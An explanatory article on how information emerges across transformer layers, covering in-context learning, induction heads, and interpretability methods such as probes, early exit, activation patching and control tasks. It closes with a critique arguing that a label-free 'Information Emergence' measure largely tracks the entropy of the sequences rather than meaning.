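# How semantic and task information emerges across transformer layers in synthetic and natural text

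## What is a transformer layer, and what does learning from context ask of it?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by passing it through a stack of similar layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer adjusts a set of vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the text, and after the last layer the network uses one of those vectors to predict the next word. Some researchers study what the vectors contain at different layers, such as where the meaning of a passage becomes available or where the vectors begin to differ according to the task in the prompt. Some of them train small transformers on artificial puzzles, while others examine full-sized language models processing ordinary language. The two approaches may not give the same answers.

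One short prompt is enough to introduce most of the ideas: "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo; Egypt,". A capable language model continues it with "Cairo".

### From tokens to a prediction

The models in question are mostly decoder-only transformers, like the GPT series, in which information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Suppose each name and each mark is one token, so the prompt has ten. A lookup table then gives each token a vector, called its embedding. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports that this vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers in the smallest version of the model, and has 12,288 numbers and passes through 96 layers in the largest.

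The model predicts the next token from the last position, which holds a comma. Apart from positional information, that comma's embedding is the same as any other comma's. The layers must therefore move to that position, or compute there, all the information that favours "Cairo" over the rest of the vocabulary.

A layer has two steps. The attention step moves information between positions. It has several heads that run in parallel. Each head scores every position up to and including the current one by comparing a vector derived from the current position (called a query, a word that has another meaning below) with a vector derived from the position being scored (a key). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then uses these weights to average another set of vectors from the same positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the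 current position's vector. If a head at the final comma puts nearly all its weight on "Egypt", the comma's vector gains information about Egypt.

The feed-forward step involves no other positions. It expands the vector at one position, typically to several times its size, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of this field, give attention the job of routing and combining information across positions, while feed-forward steps often transform features and retrieve facts. They write the whole layer as an addition:

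new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

The feed-forward step takes the sum of the old state and the attention output as its input. The equation omits layer normalisation, a rescaling operation. The vector at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state, and the running sum that every layer adds to is called the residual stream. In a 24-layer model, the last hidden state at the final comma is therefore the comma's embedding plus 48 vectors, two from each layer.

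*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that information added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. The paper also reports hints that some heads and feed-forward neurons do remove information, by adding the negative of what is already there. So a property can be measurable at one layer and gone by a later one. Measurements are also limited by position, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. At every layer, the hidden state at "France" is the same whatever comes afterwards, so no measurement there could reveal that the prompt is about capitals.

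After the last layer, an output layer (also called the unembedding) compares the final state with every token in the vocabulary and produces a probability for each.

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic (2023)* follows a capital-city question of this sort through GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers. After layer 18, the state still stands for "Poland". The attention step of layer 19 leaves that unchanged, and then the layer's feed-forward step turns the state into "Warsaw", at a relative depth of 0.79 (19/24). The researchers saved the feed-forward step's output vector and inserted it into runs on new text. Even when the new text was a meaningless repeating pattern, the inserted vector favoured the right capital if the state stood for "China". One example in a fairly small model can't establish a rule, but it shows the kind of change to look for when studying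 depth, where the state matches the question's subject through three quarters of the layers and matches the answer one layer later.

### Learning from context

The running prompt doesn't state that the task is to name capitals. Its first two pairs are demonstrations, which are examples of an input with its output. "Egypt" is the query, the final input, for which the model has to supply the output. Brown and colleagues use the term in-context learning for a model adapting to a task from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights. They usually gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations. They deliberately leave open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training. For capitals, recognition is the better guess. "Cairo" doesn't occur in the prompt, so the model can only get it from its weights, and the demonstrations only indicate which fact about Egypt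 to produce.

A hidden state partway through this process might carry information about which words are present, what the text means, or which task the examples demonstrate. These are easy to confuse, but small changes to the prompt can separate them. In "Moldova, Chisinau; Georgia," and "Alabama, Montgomery; Georgia,", the final name is the same token with the same embedding, and the task in both is to name a capital, but the first Georgia is a country and the second is a US state. If the hidden state at "Georgia" differs between the two prompts, it may carry meaning or only a trace of the different words before it. In "France, French; Japan, Japanese; Egypt,", the final name still refers to a country, but the task is no longer to name a capital.

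Natural prompts rarely offer such clean contrasts. A text full of capital cities is usually about capital cities, so a classifier that only detects the names will seem to detect the task. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate (2025)*, a study of Gemma-2 2B (an open-weight model from Google), addresses this by corrupting country–capital prompts in several ways. One version replaces the countries with random words and keeps the capitals. Another replaces them with different countries, so that Montenegro is paired with Chisinau and Panama with Tbilisi. This version still contains countries and capitals, but matches them incorrectly.

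Even an intact prompt can leave the task undecided. Paris and Tokyo are also the largest cities in their countries, and so is Cairo. The demonstrations fit "give the largest city" just as well, the correct answer is the same, and nobody outside the model can tell from that answer which task it performed. (With Turkey as the query, the two tasks would part ways, at Ankara and Istanbul.)

### Synthetic tasks and natural text

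A synthetic task removes this doubt because the experimenter writes the rule that generates the data. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers (2026)*, one task uses a loaded die. For each sequence, the researchers choose the die's six probabilities, roll it many times, and give the transformer only the rolls. Other tasks hide the weights of a linear equation, the transition probabilities of a Markov chain (a process in which each symbol depends only on the one before), or a string of balanced brackets. The network never receives the hidden variable, but the experimenter knows it and can compare it with the hidden states at every layer.

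The best possible answer is often known as well. *In-Context Occam's Razor (2025)* describes earlier experiments in which transformers trained on random linear-regression problems handled new ones by computing the least-squares solution, the standard textbook method. Experimenters who know the solution can look for it inside the network.

Synthetic data also allow control over surface cues. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a recall task in which the answer to "a b … a" is "b" and the answer to "u v … u" is "v". Consistent relabelling changes every token but not the rule, so an experimenter can ensure that no particular word reveals the task. Words in natural text, such as "France" in a newspaper, can't be relabelled in this way.

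Synthetic tasks usually lack the statistical properties of natural language. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) identifies three such properties. Words come in bursts, so a name that appears once in a document tends to appear again soon. A few words are very common, while many others are rare. Meanings also change with context, as the meaning of "Georgia" does. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer on sequences of handwritten characters and labels, adding such features one at a time. More burstiness, more rare classes and less stable labels all strengthened learning from context, and generally weakened the network's use of associations stored in its weights. When the distribution of class frequencies was skewed, close to that of words in many languages, a single network could both learn from context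 and use stored associations.

The running prompt requires both abilities, since the demonstrations indicate the relation and the weights supply the city. In the recall task, the prompt already contains the answer. A layer-by-layer account of one task may therefore not fit the other, which matters when comparing synthetic and natural text. Some researchers who work with synthetic tasks acknowledge this. *SCIT (2026)*, a study of models that reason in internal states instead of written steps, warns that the mechanisms it found on artificial two-step arithmetic may differ from those used for ordinary word problems, which have varied wording and irrelevant details.

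The line between synthetic and natural text is also not perfectly sharp. Musat and colleagues' synthetic tasks include features of natural text, such as rare tokens, bursts and ambiguous names ("Alan" usually precedes "Turing" but sometimes "Baker"), but the rule that generates the data is still known.

### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for learning from context is the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. Elhage and colleagues found it in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward steps. Without punctuation and with one country repeated, the running example becomes "France Paris Japan Tokyo France". In one layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the state at "Paris" also carries information about "France". In a later layer, the induction head at the final "France" finds the matching information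 at "Paris" and copies "Paris" forward as the prediction. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains why a standard transformer needs two layers for this. The states at "Paris" and the second "France" initially have no information in common, so the induction head has nothing to match until an earlier layer copies information about the first "France" into the state at "Paris".

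Literal copying can't answer the original prompt, though, because "Egypt" doesn't appear earlier in it. A head that matched only the final comma would find "Paris" and "Tokyo", which are capitals but not Egypt's. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that large models contain looser versions of the circuit, which match similar items as well as identical ones, and that these might account for most in-context learning. Their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones.

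Later work has narrowed that proposal. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled attention heads in 12 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on 19 natural-language tasks, with ten demonstrations per prompt. Accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads rather than induction heads. The output of function-vector heads encodes the task (a task vector, in the wider literature), and they sit slightly deeper than induction heads on average. In models above a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the heads that scored highly on the function-vector measure reduced accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

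Part of the disagreement is about what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues use the term for any fall in prediction error as the context grows, and they measure it by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrows as models get larger. Repeating a surname from the previous page can lower this error, but it is a different skill from the one that produces "Cairo".

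Models also copy in more than one way. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) describe concept-level induction heads, which copy whole lexical units instead of single tokens and support word-by-word translation. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. This is decent evidence that models can copy meaning separately from exact wording.

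### Emergence over depth, training and size

"Emergence" has three uses in this literature, and only one concerns depth. In emergence over depth, a property becomes available in the hidden states at some layer during a single run of a trained model, with the weights and prompt fixed. For example, "Warsaw" becomes available at layer 19.

Studies of emergence over training compare saved copies of one model as its weights change. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Over the same period, the drop in prediction error from the 50th token to the 500th grew from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 (a nat is a unit based on natural logarithms). One-layer models showed this jump only when the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could also do the previous-token step.

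Studies of emergence over model size compare different models. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster with size when models were given demonstrations than when they were not. Researchers dispute whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. As Barez and colleagues recount, a score that counts only exactly correct answers can jump while the probability of the right answer rises smoothly. This explains some reported cases but not others, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures.

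The order in which parts of a network develop during training can differ from their order in depth. Musat and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, trained a two-layer attention-only network on pairs that it could either memorise or look up in the prompt. The network memorised first, storing the associations in the output layer at the end of the stack, and developed the previous-token step in layer 1 later. Memorising first also slowed learning to look pairs up, because examples that the network already answers from memory provide almost no training signal for lookup. The remaining signal is approximately the fraction r + (1 − r)v, where r is the share of queries with rare tokens and v is the share of common-token queries whose partner in the prompt is not the usual one. If both are 10 percent, the lookup circuit trains on about 19 percent of the signal it would otherwise get.

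## How can one tell what a layer contains?

In the smallest GPT-3, the state at the final comma of "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo; Egypt," is a list of 768 numbers after each layer. The numbers are unlabeled, and a property such as the task may be spread over many of them, so researchers study them indirectly. They train classifiers on the states, convert them into provisional predictions, copy them from one run into another, or measure how they are arranged. These methods can give different results for the same layer because they test different things.

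### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier or regression model trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states, while the model's own weights stay fixed. To find out where the task becomes readable, an experimenter could write 1,000 prompts for naming capitals and 1,000 for giving nationality adjectives ("France, French; Japan, Japanese; Egypt,"), run them through the model, and save the state at the final comma after layer 1. The experimenter then trains a probe to predict the task from 1,600 of the saved states and tests it on the other 400, preferably from prompts with countries not used in training. Repeating this with a new probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy over depth.

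Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used classifiers of the form

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W and b are the probe's weights, and p gives a probability for each label. With two labels, such a probe draws a flat boundary through the space of states and assigns one label to each side. Training it is a convex problem, so the probe can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

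High accuracy on held-out prompts shows that a linear probe can predict the label from that layer and position. The prediction may rest on the names of cities rather than the task, and showing that the model uses the property requires separate experiments. *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method (Belinkov, 2021), attributes this gap between prediction and use to the procedure, in which researchers train the probe separately from the model and score it without reference to the model's original task. Low accuracy may mean that the property is absent, or that it sits at another position or in a form that no linear boundary can separate.

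Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict the length of a model's answer in tokens from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the probe had an average error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median. A regression that used only the prompt's words and length had an average error of 50.5, so about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess did not require hidden states.

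### Early exit

Early exit, also known as the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to a state from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary and needs no new classifier. The previous section's finding that "Warsaw" replaced "Poland" at layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium came from this method.

When "Warsaw" is the top-ranked token, the state already points towards it in the directions that the output layer uses, though later layers may still change the prediction. When the top-ranked tokens make no sense, one can conclude little, because training fitted the output layer to final states, and earlier layers may hold the same information in other directions. The method also shows only what a next token can express, so a state that encodes a task such as "name the capital", but not yet the answer, may look like noise.

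Training a new output layer for each depth removes the mismatch in directions. This amounts to cutting off the later layers and retraining the output layer. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) does this with small transformers trained on an artificial grammar. The method is then a linear probe whose label is the next token, so it has the same limits as other probes.

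### Activation patching

Unlike probes and early exit, activation patching changes the model's run. The experimenter replaces a hidden state in one run with a state saved from another run, then computes the remaining layers.

Suppose the state saved at the final comma of "France, Paris; Japan, Tokyo; Kenya," replaces the state at the same position in "France, French; Japan, Japanese; Egypt,". Without the patch, the model should complete the second prompt with "Egyptian". If the patched run produces "Cairo", the saved state contained the task, and later layers took the country from the second prompt. If it produces "Nairobi", the saved state also contained the country, or the finished answer. If both prompts ended with Egypt, both cases would produce "Cairo" and could not be distinguished. The result also depends on which layer is patched. A patch after the last layer always gives "Nairobi",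 since only the output layer remains to act on it.

If patching a state changes the output, that is causal evidence, which a probe can't provide. But patching replaces the whole vector at once, so it doesn't show which of the vector's properties caused the change, and the patched run may contain combinations of states that ordinary text never produces. An unchanged output doesn't prove that the state was irrelevant, because later layers may get the same information from positions that the experimenter didn't patch.

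### Comparing groups of hidden states

Researchers can also measure the distances between states. If states from capital prompts lie closer to one another than to states from adjective prompts, the task helps to organise the space at that layer. Other comparisons need no labels. For example, *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) followed the same texts through the layers of 31 models on 30 datasets and measured three kinds of change.

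One measure finds the main directions in which the states vary at each layer and calculates the angles between those directions at adjacent layers. Another scores how many of its nearest neighbours each text keeps from one layer to the next. If a text has ten neighbours at each layer and the two sets share eight, they contain twelve different texts in total, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67. The last measure groups nearby texts at each layer and compares the groups with those at the final layer.

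In the six general-purpose language models, neighbourhoods were more stable in the last third of the layers than in the first third, by 0.12 on this score. The difference was only 0.015 in encoder-based embedding models, which read text in both directions and turn it into vectors for uses such as search. Such results show where in the network neighbourhoods change, but not why. Two texts may become neighbours because they share a topic, a length or a final word, and only labels or controlled inputs can distinguish these explanations.

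### Less information, better probes

Probe accuracy often rises with depth, which seems to conflict with a theorem. The data processing inequality states that computing on data can't increase the information it holds about anything else. Each layer computes its states from those of the layer before, using fixed weights. So, if T is a property of the prompt and H(l) is the full set of states after layer l, then

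I(T; H(l+1)) ≤ I(T; H(l))

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. Alain and Bengio set out this puzzle for image classifiers. In ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, the error of their linear probes fell almost steadily from 94 percent after the first block they measured to 31 percent after the last, although no block could have added information about the image.

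In a transformer, a single position can gain information about the task from one layer to the next, even though the full set of positions cannot. Before the first layer, the vector at the final comma is the same in a capital prompt as in an adjective prompt of the same length, so it holds zero bits about which task the prompt sets. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the comma's state can then hold the whole bit needed to choose between two equally common tasks. The full set of states held that bit from the start. The data processing inequality limits the information in the comma's new state to what the comma and all earlier positions together held one layer earlier.

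Yet accuracy can also rise when a probe reads every position. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain how. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. They replace it with a chosen family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about Y given X becomes the lowest average surprise that any member of the family can achieve:

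H_V(Y|X) = minimum over f in V of the average of −log f[x](y)

where f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true value y after seeing x. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that predictors may only approach.) Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the uncertainty when the predictor sees nothing. If V contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear ones, it is closely related to the familiar scores of linear probes.

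A toy case shows why computation can raise usable information. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, one for each of two countries in a prompt, with +1 for Africa and −1 for Asia, and that all four combinations are equally common. The property is whether the countries share a continent. The two numbers determine the answer, so the state holds one full bit about it. But no straight line separates (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) from the two mixed cases, so the best linear probe gives a probability of 50 percent every time, and the usable information is zero. If a feed-forward step adds a third number, the product of the other two, a linear probe can read the answer perfectly. Usable information rises from zero to one bit, while total information stays the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear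 encoding has high total information but little that a restricted reader can use. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the plain text but which people can use only after someone has decoded it.

Total information may not fall at all in a transformer. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in decoder-only models two different prompts almost surely lead to different final states at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components, random initial weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. The full set of states at every layer then also identifies the prompt, which turns the inequality into an equality: any property that the prompt fixes has the same mutual information with every layer. A perfect measurement of total information over all positions would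 therefore give a flat line, whatever the model was doing. (Neural networks that estimate mutual information from samples are the subject of the next section.)

The researchers also compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical at any layer of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. They then recovered 20-token prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, using one layer's states at every position. Their algorithm runs the model on candidate tokens until the resulting state matches the observed one, which takes far more computation than a linear probe. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also stresses that the information is present and that the difficulty is extracting it efficiently. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks the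 information.

A rise in probe accuracy across layers doesn't prove that the network has learned anything, because random transformations can also make a property easier to read. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8 to 2 percent across the layers before any training.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe can learn to compute a property from a layer's states even if the states don't already represent it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They used ELMo, a recurrent language model from before transformers became dominant, which has two contextual layers above a layer of context-free word vectors. The real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed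 random label. If "run" was assigned "adjective", every "run" counted as an adjective. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the first contextual layer, a linear probe had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had a selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The larger probe gained 0.1 points on real labels and 21.6 on random ones, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the states. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 while lowering accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe, randomly switches off some of its inputs during training, but it didn't reliably raise selectivity. A property may still be present when selectivity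 is low. Barez and colleagues treat low selectivity as leaving open whether the probe relied on the property or on spurious features.

The control relies on the assumption that states can't contain anything about random labels, but a state that identifies the word contains all a probe needs to look up its label. For example, in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that uses a learned prompt in place of a separate classifier scored 74.48 percent on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it was the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite.

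Control tasks also work best for properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to probes that predict which states from written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases at the layers examined. The average margin in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a successful state above a failed one, was 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

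### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message. A hundred yes-or-no labels take 100 bits without a model, but only about 15 if a shared probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, because −log₂ 0.9 is about 0.15.

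Bob also needs the probe. In the version called online coding, Alice sends a small block of labels without a model, and both train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until the data run out. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block, given the probe trained on all earlier blocks)

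If a probe learns the rule from few examples, most of the later blocks can be encoded in few bits, whereas a probe that has to memorise continues to need many. A second version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and the two versions gave similar results.

Codelength and accuracy differ most clearly at ELMo's context-free layer. There, a probe with two hidden layers reached 93.7 percent accuracy on real parts of speech and 96.3 percent on random labels, as if the layer encoded the random labels better. But the real labels had the shorter codelength, at 173 kilobits against 302. Accuracy also ranked the two contextual layers differently depending on the random seed, while codelength favoured the first layer every time. With one seed, the first layer's accuracy was 97.48 percent and the second's 97.31, and with another they were 97.38 and 97.48.

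Selectivity is higher for the second. The table combines Hewitt and Liang's linear-probe results with Voita and Titov's online codelengths, both for the same model and corpus.

| ELMo contextual layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Selectivity | Codelength, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 96 kilobits |
| Second | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 115 kilobits |

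The second layer's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from lower accuracy on the random labels. Word identity is harder to read from that layer, so a probe has less chance to memorise the labels. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy may therefore come from easier access to word identity instead of a better encoding of grammar. Codelength measures only how compactly the labels can be encoded given the states, so it doesn't penalise a probe for relying on word identity. On this evidence, parts of speech are easiest to read from the first layer, but codelength can't show whether the model encodes them there separately from the words themselves.

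### Floors and ceilings

Control tasks deal with memorisation, but a property may also be obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the whole input could support. The adjusted score is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this check to well-known results in which probes on several language models appeared to detect whether statements are true. For statements comparing two numbers, short sequences of characters and words predicted the truth with 97 to 99 percent accuracy, so a high probe score on those statements is weak evidence that a model represents truth. A harder test, with training on number comparisons and testing on Spanish–English translations, supported the original claim. The text features fell to chance (49 percent),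 while the published probes reached 97 percent.

Raw scores can also mislead when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several noisy studies, a synthetic task with a known best answer, and probed for the total precision of the evidence. On a new mix of studies, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The adjusted score rose from 78 to 82 percent, so the lower R² is not evidence that the representation deteriorated. The same caution applies to comparisons between synthetic and natural text, where both the floor and the ceiling are likely to differ.

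### Choices that move the best layer

The layer that looks best depends partly on which token positions the experimenter reads. In the capital prompt, the state at "Tokyo" could contain information about the relation between the names several layers before the state at the final comma does. The accuracy of a probe on the comma would then rise at a later layer than that of a probe on the average of all ten positions. Averaging, or pooling, can also dilute a property that is clear at one token. Jiang and colleagues pool each model's states by its recommended rule where one exists. This is sensible for judging models as people use them, but some of the difference between model families may come from the pooling.

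Reading more token positions can change a probe's result even when the layer stays the same. Merzouk and colleagues predicted the remaining length of an answer from the state at every token. For Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics problems, the average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 when the estimate was taken at the end of the prompt and counted down. The states within the answer therefore added readable information. But these probes read all layers joined together, so they are a good test of whether the information is readable but can't show which layers contain it.

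Probe results also depend on where in the layer the probe is applied. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compares probes on the residual stream with probes on the attention output. For predicting a word's dictionary form, accuracy in the middle layers was roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention output. The attention output contains only what that layer's attention step adds to the residual stream, which also carries what earlier layers added.

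Probe capacity can shift the curve too. In the example of the two continents, a nonlinear probe could read the property before the feed-forward step, but a linear probe could read it only afterwards. Belinkov recounts the argument of Pimentel and colleagues that the most powerful probe gives the best estimate of the information present, while other researchers favour linear probes because they are less able to compute the property themselves. A strong enough probe is a problem for studying depth, because it could in principle read any property of the prompt at every layer, which would make the curve flat.

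One compromise is to allow some nonlinearity but limit the probe's size relative to its training data. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) shows that, for balanced yes-or-no labels, if the states held no information about the labels, a probe that can store P bits could exceed 50 percent accuracy on N training examples by at most an amount proportional to √(P/N). Quadrupling the number of examples halves this limit. A small probe that scores well on a large training set must therefore be using information in the states, though that information may be no more than which words the prompt contains.

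## Does mutual information between layers measure meaning?

Most probes need labels, such as parts of speech or the task in a prompt, and there is no agreed set of labels for meaning. In *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed Information Emergence (IE), a measure that needs no labels. IE compares the information a layer passes on about a whole sequence with the information it passes on about single tokens. They interpret a positive value as a sign that the layer has captured meaning the tokens have only in combination. They applied IE to artificial lists and to natural text, and found a different pattern in each.

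The difference is real, but most of it follows from the number of different sequences in each dataset, which anyone can calculate without running a model. It therefore probably has little to do with meaning.

### From single tokens to a whole sequence

Suppose the text is "large language model", with three tokens. The state at "model" can draw on all three, so Chen and colleagues call it the macro variable. To get the micro variables, they run "large", "language" and "model" through the network separately, each as if it were the entire text. They then estimate the mutual information between each state before a layer and the corresponding state after it:

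IE(l) = I(M(l); M(l+1)) − average over t of I(m_t(l); m_t(l+1))

Here M(l) is the macro state that enters layer l, M(l+1) is the macro state that leaves it, and m_t is the state of token t on its own. Mutual information depends on how states vary across many texts, so IE can be calculated for a collection of sequences but not for a single sentence.

An example with parity shows how a whole can carry information that its parts lack. Take three random bits, and let a layer replace them with three new ones. The only rule is that the parity, meaning whether the sum is odd or even, stays the same with probability γ = 0.9. The input 000 then leads to each of the four even outputs (000, 011, 101 and 110) with probability 0.225, and to each of the four odd ones with probability 0.025. Whatever the first input bit was, the first output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same goes for the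 other positions. Each micro term is therefore zero. The macro variable is the parity, and its term is

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits

so IE is also 0.53 bits. An earlier version of the work, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Emergence in Large Language Models*, uses the same formula to measure emergence in general, and calculates that IE is exactly 1 bit when parity never changes.

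A transformer differs from this example in two ways. First, with fixed weights, its layers are deterministic. Second, its state at the last token is a vector of a thousand or more numbers that doesn't have to compress anything, whereas parity compresses three bits into one.

### Lists and sentences

For the synthetic data, Chen and colleagues chose 25 country names that are single tokens and wrote out every ordered list of four different names, with a comma after each, such as "France, Mexico, Egypt, Russia,". This gives 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 = 303,600 lists. They also made 524,160 lists of five from 16 animals and 360,360 lists of five from 15 colours. They call each item a demonstration, though it has no separate input and output. The implied task is to name another member of the category.

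The natural text consists of 300,000 eight-token sequences from each of OpenOrca and OpenHermes, two large collections of questions and answers. Every sequence starts at the beginning of a sentence. The main experiments used GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL, Gemma (2.5 billion parameters) and OpenLlama (3 billion).

On the lists, IE rose at each new item and stayed roughly level at the comma after it. On natural text, it rose with each token and levelled off around the sixth. IE also reached higher values on the lists. The researchers concluded that demonstrations help a model capture meaning beyond what natural text provides, up to about seven items.

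They then tried longer demonstrations of the form "happy sentiment: positive,". IE again stayed level within each demonstration and rose at the next. An appendix repeats the test with SST-2, a standard set of sentences labelled as positive or negative. Each demonstration contained a full review, a fixed phrase about its emotion, and the label. IE rose from one demonstration to the next, as in the lists, but also rose slowly within each, as in natural text. These curves were noisier because some reviews had 20 tokens and others 50, so the same token position could fall in different parts of the template.

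### Counting the possible lists

The entropy of a random choice among n equally likely options is log₂ n bits. A list's first country has 25 options, its first two together have 600, and so on. Chen and colleagues don't compare their estimates with these entropies, so the table shows both. The first three columns are the entropy calculation, and the others are their estimates of mutual information at each country, before they subtract the term for single tokens.

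| Countries so far | Possible lists | Entropy (bits) | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | Gemma | OpenLlama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 600 | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 13,800 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 15.3 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| 4 | 303,600 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.4 | 44.1 | 52.3 |

For one or two countries, the estimates are almost exactly the entropy of the list so far, and for three they are somewhat too high. For four, they are impossibly high, because the list determines every hidden state, so two states can't share more information than the list's 18.2 bits (12.6 nats).

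The steps in the curve come from the commas. A comma always follows a country, so it adds no entropy and the curve stays flat there. In the sentiment demonstrations, the word "happy" determines "positive", and the rest is fixed text. The SST-2 reviews contain varied words, so entropy grows within each review. In natural text, almost every token could have been different, so the curve rises smoothly.

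Adding a token can never reduce the entropy of a sequence:

H(first t+1 tokens) = H(first t tokens) + H(next token, given the first t)

and the last term can't be negative. This weakens one of the paper's main arguments for the measure. On OpenOrca, IE rose with every token while accuracy, exact match and the model's loss went up and down, and the researchers took the steady rise as evidence that IE follows the growing meaning of a sentence. But the entropy of meaningless text would rise too.

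GPT-2 XL's values on natural text level off for the same reason. At the first layer listed for OpenOrca, they are 8.4, 13.7, 16.0, 17.3, 17.2, 17.7, 18.0 and 17.3. If all 300,000 sequences are different, the sample's entropy is log₂ 300,000, again 18.2 bits. A much larger sample could support higher values, so the plateau at the sixth token may reflect the dataset's size rather than the point at which a sentence's meaning becomes clear.

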